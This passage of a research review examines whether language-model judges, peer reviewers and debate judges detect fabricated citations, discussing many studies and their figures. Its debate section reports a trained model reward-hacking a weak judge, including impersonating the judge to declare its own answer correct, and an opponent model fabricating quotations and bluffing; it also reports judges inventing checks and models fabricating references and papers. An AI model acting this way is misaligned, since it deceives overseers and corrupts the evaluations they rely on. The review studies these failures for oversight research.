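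When a claim is true, Khurana and colleagues interpret a hallucination as the model denying a correct fact. But the label is only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a model that rejected the claim from one that accepted it and made something up about the source. The table gives the share of responses in the subset labelled as hallucinations.

| Model | False claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Rise over true claim with no citation |
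| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 43.8% | 22.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.0% | 37.3% | 19.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.0% | 47.1% | 15.0 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 22.7% | 10.2 points |
| Phi-4 Mini | 21.5% | 40.6% | 3.8 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.2% | 24.1% | 3.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 3.2 points |

Fabricated citations made every model 3 to 22 points worse on true claims. The paper calls true claims with fabricated citations the worst condition for every model, but by its own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on false claims with no citation.

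Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 15.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.2. These increases were close to those from fabricated citations. Some of the real citations were unrelated to the claim. The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic sources, so the team attached details of papers and cases from the other three fields. Fabricated citations did the most harm in general knowledge, where the rates on true claims were 78% for Llama 3.1 8B and 77% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

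Khurana and colleagues describe the result on true claims as a failure under authority pressure. That description fits the result poorly, because a model that deferred to citations should have accepted more true claims when they came with one. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the hallucination rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini by 6.5 to 13.9 points, and these three models also had the largest rises in those rates on true claims. Both changes would follow if a citation made the models more likely to call any claim false, much as a judge with a lower threshold for flagging catches more fakes and raises more false alarms.

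Two smaller findings also point to suspicion in some models. It made no consistent difference whether the invented paper was attributed to a leading journal or an obscure one. And when DeepSeek V3.2 assessed legal claims, its rate was 7% with a citation from law and 36% with one from another field. But authority bias fits the results for both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini better than suspicion does, because fabricated citations also worsened their performance on false claims, by up to 4.6 points.

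Each of these models responded to one claim at a time, rather than judging an argument by scoring an answer or choosing between two. The results raise the possibility that a judge would reject a sound premise because of the source attached to it, but we can't tell from them how much the argument's score would change.

### Warning the judge about fake citations

Yin, Wu and colleagues (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, 2026) asked newer models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They first had a Llama model rewrite both answers, adding one or two fake citations and some scholarly language to the wrong answer and making the right one casual or hesitant. In one pair, the right answer is that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov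 et al." as evidence that phones die.

The order of the answers was random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%. The team then tried two remedies:

- A warning in the judge's prompt described authority bias and told the judge to ignore the presence or absence of references. Accuracy rose to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%.
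- In self-debiasing, the model first judged as usual, then examined its own verdict for authority bias, and then decided again. Accuracy rose to 84.4%, 82.4% and 65.6%.

The low starting scores don't measure the effect of the fake citations alone, because the team changed both answers at once and gives no score for the unaltered pairs. A judge might choose the wrong answer because of the fake citation, because the right answer sounded unsure, or because it would have chosen the misconception anyway. To separate these causes, the team would need to test each pair unaltered, with only the wrong answer altered, with only the right answer altered, and with both altered.

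Another test in the same paper also used TruthfulQA, but the wrong answers sounded certain and had no citations, while the right ones sounded hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.0%, and the other two judges scored above 92%. Hesitant wording alone doesn't seem to mislead these judges much, so the citations and scholarly language probably account for a good part of the errors in the first test. The rewriting instructions differed between the two tests, so the difference in scores isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

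The gains from the warning are also hard to interpret, because some of them may come from a new bias against citations. The wrong answer was always the one with citations, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. Detecting this bias would require pairs in which the right answer cites a genuine source.

The self-debiasing results are the most direct evidence that a judge can recognise a fake without changing its verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 cases. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-debiasing corrected only 28. Yin and colleagues report that the model typically failed by recognising that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but concluding that its verdict was unbiased because the wrong answer was still relevant to the question. Models that review papers can also flag a problem and still recommend acceptance.

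This recognition came just after the model had read a description of authority bias. When the team asked it to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. The only failure printed in the paper is an odd example of a fabricated citation. The question is what link Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed, and the wrong answer cites that paper, which *The Lancet* did publish in 1998 and later retracted.

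The judges in all these experiments worked from the text alone. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an example in which two judges could inspect a database that an AI agent had moved. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also received a false "expert" assessment, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. The false assessment was an opinion rather than a citation, but the example shows that a judge can establish the right facts and still give the wrong verdict.

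### Whether the explanation mentions the cue

A judge's explanation might show whether a fake citation influenced its verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this in *The Silent Judge*, using labels instead of citations. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers, each labelled with an author or a date, and then swapped the labels.

On questions that ask for a simple explanation, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as coming from a human expert and the other as coming from an unknown source. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. Labels giving the date as 2025 or 1950 moved its choices by 30 points. Yet neither model mentioned a label as a reason for its verdict in any condition, and both wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness instead. The prompt's request for only a brief explanation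 may have contributed to this, but it can't easily explain a rate of exactly zero.

Judges may be more open about the influence of citations than about the influence of labels saying who wrote the text. In case studies by Ye and colleagues, a judge openly favoured answers for their citations, which were fake, and GPT-4o-mini openly criticised references in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues. A citation is part of the answer, so a judge can more easily present it as a legitimate reason for a verdict. An explanation that praises an answer for its fake sources would reveal the bias, but it wouldn't show that the judge recognised the sources might be fake, so it would still count as a miss in a test of detection.

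In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied how a judge's explanations change when it sees a misleading cue. They gave five small open models pairs of summaries with labels such as "LLM", or with meaningless badges that looked credible. They also tested padding and a confident tone. None of the cues was a citation, and the team measured how the explanations shifted rather than whether they mentioned the cue's influence.

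Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations with labels differed from those without by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is suspiciously high, because by the paper's formula it would mean that the measuring software represented the two explanations as near opposites, which is unlikely for two texts about the same summaries. A second measure, which compared the explanations' wording with descriptions of the labels, varied more between models. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations leaned towards the label, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's and at most about 10% of the other three models'.

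Tapwal and colleagues also had the judge write notes on each summary, with quotations, before scoring, and then base its verdict only on those notes. Under the ordinary prompt, the models changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts when told that the labels had been false. With the notes, they changed between 5% and 22%. A similar procedure might stop a judge from giving credit for a citation merely because it is there, but notes taken from the text alone would not establish whether the cited work exists.

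## Fabricated sources in debates, long arguments and papers

A judge that reviews a paper or rules on a debate has to follow the reasoning, compare numbers and weigh objections, and a false citation may be one of forty references in the text. Few experiments, if any, have tested directly whether judges notice by planting invented references in model-written arguments and counting unprompted flags, with and without search. Liu and colleagues planted non-existent cases in legal briefs, but they asked their models to find citation errors. The closest test of a judge assessing a whole text uses scientific papers with support errors, where the cited works exist but the papers misreport them.

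### Planted citation errors in scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues made four copies each of 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 recent machine learning preprints. They left one copy clean and planted four errors in each of the others: a citation error, a numerical error, a mathematical error and a more general fault, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. (One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors.) That gave 45 citation errors in each field. The subtlest citation errors changed a value quoted from another paper by one standard deviation, the intermediate ones credited a paper with the wrong method, and the most blatant reversed a cited paper's conclusion. The preprints were newer than the training data of every model tested, so no model could have learned the original wording.

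Twelve automated reviewers then read the papers. Three models received a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report, which tested whether they would catch fabricated citations without being told to look for them. The same three also received a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions for checking citations, mathematics and numbers. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers from a preprint archive, received both kinds of prompt. Skepthical, the team's own system, retrieves the cited papers and has a model compare each one with the claims that rely on it.

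Three models from different developers scored each review by voting on whether it had identified the planted error. Their first votes were unanimous in 93.5% of cases, but the team compared the scoring with a human annotator's on only one paper. The table gives catch rates for citation and numerical errors in astrophysics.

| Reviewer | Prompt | Citation errors caught | Numerical errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
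| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 4% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 9% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 22% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 11% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 27% | 91% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 47% | 80% |

GPT-5.5, the best of the three models with the one-sentence prompt, caught only 10 of the 45 citation errors. The same reviews caught four out of five numerical errors, so careless reading doesn't explain the misses. A reviewer can often find a numerical error by comparing two parts of the paper, but it usually has to know what a source says to notice that the paper misreports it.

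The detailed prompt made no clear difference to how many citation errors the models caught. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught a few more with it and GPT-5.5 caught slightly fewer, but the margins of error were roughly 6 to 13 points, so all three changes could be noise. But the same prompt raised Gemini's catch rate for numerical errors from 13% to 58%. Instructions seem to help a reviewer more when the evidence it needs is already in the text it is reviewing.

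Access to papers helped most when the system required the reviewer to use it. Claude Code could have fetched many of the cited papers, but it caught only 27% of the citation errors, while Skepthical caught 47%. The gap may partly reflect the models used, because Skepthical combines models from three developers and Claude Code used only one. Zubeldia and colleagues built both the benchmark and Skepthical, though they froze Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers appeared.

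Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning. It caught 53% of the citation errors there, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code caught 58% to 60% with the detailed prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature better, which would fit Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalls highly cited papers more accurately. But the team used a different model to write the errors in each field, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro for machine learning, so the machine-learning errors may have been easier to spot.

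Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies, so the better reviewers did not get their results by objecting to everything. Two small open models trained for reviewing, one of them on about 79,000 conference reviews, caught at most 3% of all the planted errors in either field.

It isn't obvious whether invented references would be easier or harder to catch than these errors. A reviewer working from memory may recognise that a famous paper found the opposite of what the text claims, but an invented paper contradicts nothing it remembers. For that reviewer, the machine-learning results probably overstate the catch rate for invented references. A reviewer that has to retrieve every source would at least find that the invented paper can't be retrieved, but it would need a rule for what to do next, because many genuine papers are also unavailable online.

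### Invented references at a conference of AI authors

Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, accidentally came close to testing whether model reviewers detect fabricated citations. Models were the papers' main authors and also reviewed them. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS conference's guidelines. Separately, the organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference. It found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the submissions, or 56%.

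More than half of the papers therefore probably contained the kind of fabricated citation that models produce on their own, although some flagged references may be real works that the search failed to find. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many of the model reviews mentioned a fabricated citation, so the catch rate for the conference is unknown.

The problems that the organisers quote from the reviews are all visible within the papers themselves. One reviewer identified a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three identified a mismatch between another paper's abstract and its content. The organisers had also refined the reviewers' instructions until the scores correlated well with human scores on past conference papers. This procedure rewards agreement with human reviewers, so it would reward checking references only if the human reviewers had checked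 them too. The papers and reviews are public, so someone could still compare the flagged references with what each reviewer wrote.

### Reviewers who raise a concern and accept anyway

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested reviewers on entirely fabricated papers. GPT-5 wrote the papers on AI topics, with invented results and no experiments. Three OpenAI models that were already a little dated, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper once. They saw only the paper and could not search the literature or run code.

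The team did not count how many of these papers' references existed, and a reviewer could become suspicious for many other reasons, such as results that looked too good. The figures below are therefore detection rates for fabricated papers and can't be used as catch rates for fabricated citations.

The team set the acceptance threshold by having the panel review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and choosing the average score that best reproduced the conference's 32% acceptance rate. At that threshold, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had written them. With a slightly lower threshold, it accepted between 49% and 82%.

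GPT-5 then read the reviews and recorded whether each one raised a concern about the paper's integrity. Across the six groups of papers, o3 raised integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of its reviews, o4-mini in 2% to 8%, and GPT-4.1 in 1% to 8%. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases. For o4-mini the range was 50% to 100%, but it raised so few concerns that those percentages probably describe only a handful of papers.

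This matters for planted citations too. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved similarly in Yin and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter who counts flags will credit such a judge with a catch, but a developer who trains a model on the judge's scores would still reward the fabrication.

Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers directly whether a paper seemed to contain fabricated or unsupported material. They tested two prompts on 50 real submissions and 50 fabricated papers. One prompt asked for a review and a label answering that question, and the other asked for the label alone.

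| Reviewer | Task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Review and label | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3 | Label only | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| o4-mini | Review and label | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | Label only | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and label | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Label only | 24.0% | 12.0% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that detection barely exceeded chance. That is fair for o4-mini, which flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones, and nearly fair for GPT-4.1. But it understates the performance of o3, which flagged fabricated papers 37 percentage points more often than real ones when it did the reviewing and labelling together. Even so, o3 flagged almost half of the real papers. If 2 papers in 100 were fabricated, only about 4% of the papers it flagged would be fabricated.

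The label-only prompt had its largest effect on how readily the models flagged anything. For o3, it raised the true-positive rate by 16 points and the false-positive rate by 39.

Adding the label to the review increased the share of papers for which at least one reviewer raised a concern from 57% to 86%, but it also increased the acceptance rate from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues don't report separate acceptance rates for real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. They recommend not accepting a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would make the flag affect the decision, but because o3 raises false alarms, it would also send many honest papers to senior reviewers.

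### Checking quotations in a debate

In a debate, the judge doesn't have to find every problem alone, because an opponent can point them out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) describes the hope that competition between two debaters will encourage truthful behaviour. In the original proposal for debate between AI systems, Irving and colleagues (2018) said that a judge who catches a debater in a lie should automatically vote against that debater. If lies are easier to refute than the truth, a debater playing well should never lie.

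Michael, Mahdi and colleagues dropped the rule from their own debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), partly because the judge can't always settle whether a debater has lied. For example, if one debater says that "Halvorsen and Reyes (2019)" doesn't exist and the other insists that it does, a judge without a search tool has no evidence to decide between them. With a search tool, an invented reference is about the easiest lie to expose, since one lookup may be enough.

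Michael and colleagues, and later Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, avoided part of this problem by basing their debates on a text that the debaters could quote. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked the matches as verified, so the judge could see which quotations were genuine without reading the whole source.

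With Khan and colleagues' first prompts, the model judge gave as much weight to quotations marked unverified as to those marked verified. When they altered the debates so that one side's arguments became unverified quotations, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the marks more explicitly and give the judge extra advice for its reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the side defending the wrong answer had the unverified quotations and low when the side defending the right answer had them.

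The low accuracy in the second case shows that the judge had learned to mark down whichever side lacked verified quotations, even when that side was right. The experimenters wanted this in normal use, because an honest debater can always quote accurately. But the comparison program detected the fabricated quotations, and the judge only acted on its results.

A similar system could look up each reference in a database and mark it as found or not found. But databases have gaps, and Shah and colleagues found that judges handle them badly. In their test of replaced internet standards, they deleted some entries from the record of replacements. On those items, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without commenting on the conflict. This happened even when the record line contained only the true statement that no replacement was listed.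 When the record carried a warning that it was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges recovered most of the lost catches, but their earlier false alarms also returned.

Partial checks can mislead a judge in other ways. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates in which the judge could request some fact checks. The judge sometimes misunderstood the results, and sometimes trusted a debater because a statement was true, even though it was irrelevant to the question. The models were small, and the post's author thinks a better design might prevent some of these failures. The analogous risk with citations is that a debater supports minor points with nine genuine references and the main point with a fake one. A judge that checks two of the ten at random will miss the fake in 80% of debates, and may then trust the debater more.

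Matching quotations against the source also doesn't catch support errors. A debater can quote a sentence exactly and still misrepresent what its author meant, and detecting that requires reading the surrounding passage.

### Rejecting references that come without proof

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) took a different approach in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used mathematics, where a solution can include the proof of anything it relies on. They trained a model through reinforcement learning, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. One copy of the trained model, Alice, solved a competition-style problem. In the debate version, another copy, Bob, criticised the solution before the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. None of the models had search or a calculator.

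The judge's prompt allowed Alice to use standard facts from an undergraduate degree without proof. If she relied on a more advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without proving the result in full, the judge was to mark her solution incorrect. The prompt also warned that she might cite results that don't exist.

Under this rule, the judge no longer needs to know whether an advanced theorem is real. It rejects any advanced theorem cited without a proof, and it can examine a proof using only the text. However, the judge still decides which facts are standard, so Alice could present an invented result as something every undergraduate knows. The rule also makes a solution incorrect if it cites a genuine advanced theorem without proof, even if the final answer matches the answer key.

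A rule in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the judge will enforce it. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without an opponent, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She used authoritative language and mathematical shortcuts, and the judge accepted unjustified claims and assumptions. By 60% of the way through training, she impersonated the judge or Bob in nearly all of her solutions, usually to declare the solution correct. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The team measured whether final answers were correct, so its results don't show how often the judge accepted an unproved reference.

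The rule would be hard to apply outside mathematics. In the school-day argument, the author can't prove by reasoning alone that later starts improve exam results, and has to cite someone who measured it. A judge that rejected every claim resting on an outside source would reject almost all empirical evidence, genuine or not. A milder rule might have the judge ignore each citation and assess how strong the argument is without it, but then an honest author would get no credit for finding good evidence.

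### Whether an opponent helps the judge

Kenton and colleagues found that adding Bob as an opponent kept the judge's decisions reliable for much longer during training. Alice's peak accuracy was 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the team rewarded her directly for matching the answer key. More importantly, her accuracy no longer collapsed after the peak.

Bob was not reliably honest, however. He got more reward whenever the judge ruled against Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. When he had no length limit, he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so the team limited him to 150 words.

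Bob behaved worst when the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. He then relied mainly on bluffs, routinely fabricating direct quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. These observations are qualitative, with no rate reported, but they are the clearest case here of a judge failing to catch a fabricated source in an argument. The judge had the quoted source, Alice's solution, in front of it. Simply checking the quotations against that text, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, would have exposed every invented one.

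Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had reached under the standard judge with no reply. She too used capital letters and accusations in her replies, but the judge appeared to return to the mathematical details.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, studied how a judge responds to an opponent's criticism, but did not test citations. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was correct. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In the other, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The team compared the judge's macro-F1 in the two conditions and recorded how often a correct verdict included some checking by the judge itself.

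| Judge | Stronger model | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic | Gain in macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | 99% | 98% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | 82% | 31% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

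The critic helped the three judges that kept checking. The other two did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and when they saw only the critic's first message, their checking rates fell to 16% and 25%. Elasky and colleagues describe this as the difference between treating criticism as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony. A judge that treats it as testimony summarises what each side said and picks the side it finds more believable.

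One of their examples shows how verification works. A program had to build a branching structure (a tree) of n points whose branch sizes added up to a number s. The program refused requests only when s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. With the critic, it had a specific case to try, n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself and rejected the program.

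In another example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, but the code had no such rule. The judge relied on this invented rule to dismiss the objection with high confidence. A reply that looks like careful checking therefore doesn't prove that the judge checked anything.

Besides the checking, the successful pairs had a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic had little or no advantage. Five pairs are too few to show whether the checking or the critic's advantage explains the success. The judge's prompt also mattered. The team's original version, which encouraged scepticism, made judges reject many more correct answers without making their acceptances much more reliable.

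If the same conditions hold for citations, a critic without a search tool would help very little. In the tree problem, the judge could work through the counterexample on the page, but if the critic objects that Halvorsen and Reyes never wrote the paper, even a careful judge has only the critic's word for it. The critic may have no better information than the judge, unless it is a larger model that has memorized more of the literature. A critic with search could offer firmer evidence, such as the contents page of the journal issue in which the paper supposedly appeared. The judge would still have to open that page itself, because a critic that invents quotations could also make up the page.

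A dishonest critic can also call an obscure but real paper a fabrication, at no risk if the judge can't look it up. Bob's invented quotations suggest that critics trained to win would learn this tactic. A test of debate with planted citations would therefore need to include critics that object to both genuine and fake references, and to report how often the judge sides with each kind of objection.

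Replies from the other side might limit such accusations, but the evidence on replies is mixed. They helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, removing everything after the critic's first message left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged on the three pairs where the critic helped. The critics' training may explain the difference. Bob had learned to bluff, which gave Alice something to expose, while Elasky and colleagues used models not trained to win debates.

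## Asking a model directly whether a reference exists

A critic or reviewer must recognise a reference as fake before warning a judge about it. Several studies test that ability alone by prompting a model to verify one reference at a time. Their results range from worse than guessing to nearly perfect, with OpenAI's models near both ends.

### Thirteen models that did worse than guessing

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge the same 100 references, one per prompt. Half were valid and half invalid, according to the team's own audit of papers from eight machine learning and computer security conferences. For each reference, the model had to answer true or false, with a short reason, to whether the combination of title, authors, year and venue was accurate. The team switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

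On average, the models were right about 38% of the references, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Invalid references flagged | Valid references flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | 100% | 88% | 56% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 58% | 62% | 48% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 32% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 84% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 60% | 32% |
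| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 76% | 27% |

ERNIE, a model from Baidu, came first because it rejected almost everything. It flagged all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones, so only 50 of its 94 flags, or 53%, were correct. Flagging every reference would have scored 50%. The paper lists ERNIE's catch rate of 50 out of 50 as "precision", but its precision was 53%. The six references that ERNIE accepted were all valid. This would happen by luck about 1% of the time, but it is weak evidence of skill because ERNIE was the best of 13 models.

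The other 12 models all flagged valid references more often than invalid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 27 times out of 100, a score so low that random guessing would almost never produce it. The paper doesn't explain these results, but either something about the references misled the models or something went wrong in the scoring.

Unusable answers could have lowered the scores if the team counted them as wrong. But if Claude Sonnet 4 was guessing, it would have needed about 46 unusable answers to score as low as 27%, and it followed the required format every time when the same team asked it to write references. Hunyuan and UI-TARS broke the format most often in that task, yet they ranked second and third as judges.

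The choice of references is a more likely cause. The team's checking program had flagged 2,530 references in the audited papers, and human reviewers traced 1,301 of them to real works after an extensive search. If the 50 valid references came from this group, they were unusually hard to find, and a model had good reason to doubt them. A model might well accept an invalid reference, meanwhile, if it had seen it often. For example, a wrong title for the machine-learning paper AugMix appears in 16 of the audited papers and has 220 citations on Google Scholar. But the paper doesn't say how the team picked the 100 references, so this explanation is a guess.

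A reversal in the scoring would fit the numbers too. If the program had recorded every answer the wrong way round, the true average would be 62%, Claude Sonnet 4 would be the best judge at 73%, and ERNIE would accept nearly everything. A reversal would also explain why the four models that scored highest as judges were among the five that invented the most references when asked to write some, while Claude Sonnet 4 invented relatively few. Nothing in the paper confirms an error, though, and misleading references could produce the same ordering, because training on more papers also exposes a model to more copies of a common mistake.

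The test is weak evidence about judges with working search. Xu and colleagues warn that their settings for search and reasoning may not have activated each company's own tools. When the team asked the models to write references, the average share of invented ones was about the same without search and reasoning (53%) as with them (55%). GPT-5's share rose by 16 percentage points with both turned on. Working search should have lowered these shares, so the models probably judged the 100 references mostly from memory.

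### CiteAudit's edited references

Shi and colleagues report much better results on their controlled set of 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 fakes, which they made by editing official records. They gave 1,000 of the fakes a false title and 500 a wrong venue, year or identifier. In the other 1,000, they changed the author list by adding an invented name, removing a real one, altering a name or replacing the whole list. They left each fake's other fields alone, so a fake with a false title still has real authors and a real venue. A reader could trace many of these fakes back to the original paper.

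The team's own checking system, also called CiteAudit, passes each reference through a fixed sequence of agents, each with a narrow job:

1. An extractor reads the paper and splits each reference into its title, authors, link and venue.
2. A memory agent compares the reference with those the system has already verified, and accepts it at once if it is close enough to one of them.
3. A search agent looks up any other reference on Google and downloads the top five pages. A judge agent, which runs on the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, decides whether any page matches the reference.
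4. If none does, a further agent fetches the record from Google Scholar and the judge compares again. The system flags the reference if this also fails.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, CiteAudit caught all 2,500 fakes and wrongly flagged 167 genuine references, or 4.7%. A later version revises these counts to 2,428 and 136.

The perfect score was hard to reconcile with the method. The prompt printed for the judge agent contains no identifier, and it tells the judge to accept a different year if the work is the same. A judge following it should miss fakes where only the year or the identifier is wrong. The memory agent could also treat a false title as a match if it differs by one word from the title of a verified paper.

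When asked directly whether each reference existed, GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 of the fabricated references (91%) and flagged none of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99% of the fabricated references but also flagged 94% of the genuine ones, so it rejected nearly everything.

### The same systems on references from real manuscripts

Shi and colleagues also collected 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts. The table compares the two sets, using the February figures for CiteAudit. GPTZero is a commercial detection service.

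| System | Edited set: fakes caught | Edited set: genuine flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: genuine flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteAudit | 100% | 5% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 18% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 51% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
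| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 11% | 18% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms to flagging nearly half of the genuine references, and its precision fell from 100% to 21%. The rise in false alarms is too large to be chance, because with none in 3,586 references, the upper end of the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is only about 0.1%. The lower share of fakes in the manuscripts reduces precision but doesn't affect the false-alarm rate.

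The genuine references differed between the sets. Those in the edited set came from clean official records with a labelled field for each detail, whereas manuscripts contain abbreviated venues, missing details and typos. A strict model might treat such irregularities as signs of fabrication. If untidy references were the whole explanation, the other models should also have raised more false alarms, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised far fewer, and the rates for Gemini, Qwen, Mixtral and Llama stayed the same.

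Each model's two false-alarm rates are within 0.04 percentage points of each other, although two separate samples of this size would normally differ by about one point. This closeness makes the manuscript results harder to trust, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

The team may also have run the models differently on the two sets. The paper prints the prompts for CiteAudit's own agents but not for the outside models, and it doesn't state whether the outside models could search. To investigate the disappointing results, the team tried commercial models through their web interfaces and found that they didn't reliably carry out a verifiable search, even when told to look things up. If GPT-5.2 searched for the references in one set and relied on memory for the other, its false-alarm rate could differ greatly between the two, but the paper includes no logs to check this.

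Shi and colleagues argue that their edited fakes behave like natural ones, because GPTZero caught 72% of each. But GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 18% to 47% between the two sets, so their genuine references were not equally difficult, at least for this tool.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies mixed valid and invalid references in different proportions, so their raw accuracies aren't comparable. Averaging a model's catch rate with the share of genuine references it accepts gives its expected accuracy on a test with equal numbers of genuine and invalid references, like the one Xu and colleagues used. By this measure, GPT-5.2 scored 96% on the edited references and 65% on the manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53% and 74%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on both. Their predecessors scored between 27% and 36% on Xu and colleagues' test.

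Newer models probably explain some of the gap, but they can't be the main reason, because Llama 3.3 70B scored 54% on the manuscripts while its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 35% in Xu's test.

The origin of the fakes might explain why GPT-5.2 caught more of them in the edited set than in the manuscripts. It explains less of the gap between the manuscripts and Xu's references, because both came largely from machine-learning papers and both included real works with wrong details. How each study selected its valid references could matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues kept a reference as genuine only if every key field matched an official record, while Xu's program compared only titles. Some of the references it passed as valid could therefore have a wrong year or author, and the prompt told the models to reject such references.

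Nobody has tested the effect of the prompts, because only Xu and colleagues published the prompt they gave these models. A direct test would run the same models on both collections with the same prompt and log every search.

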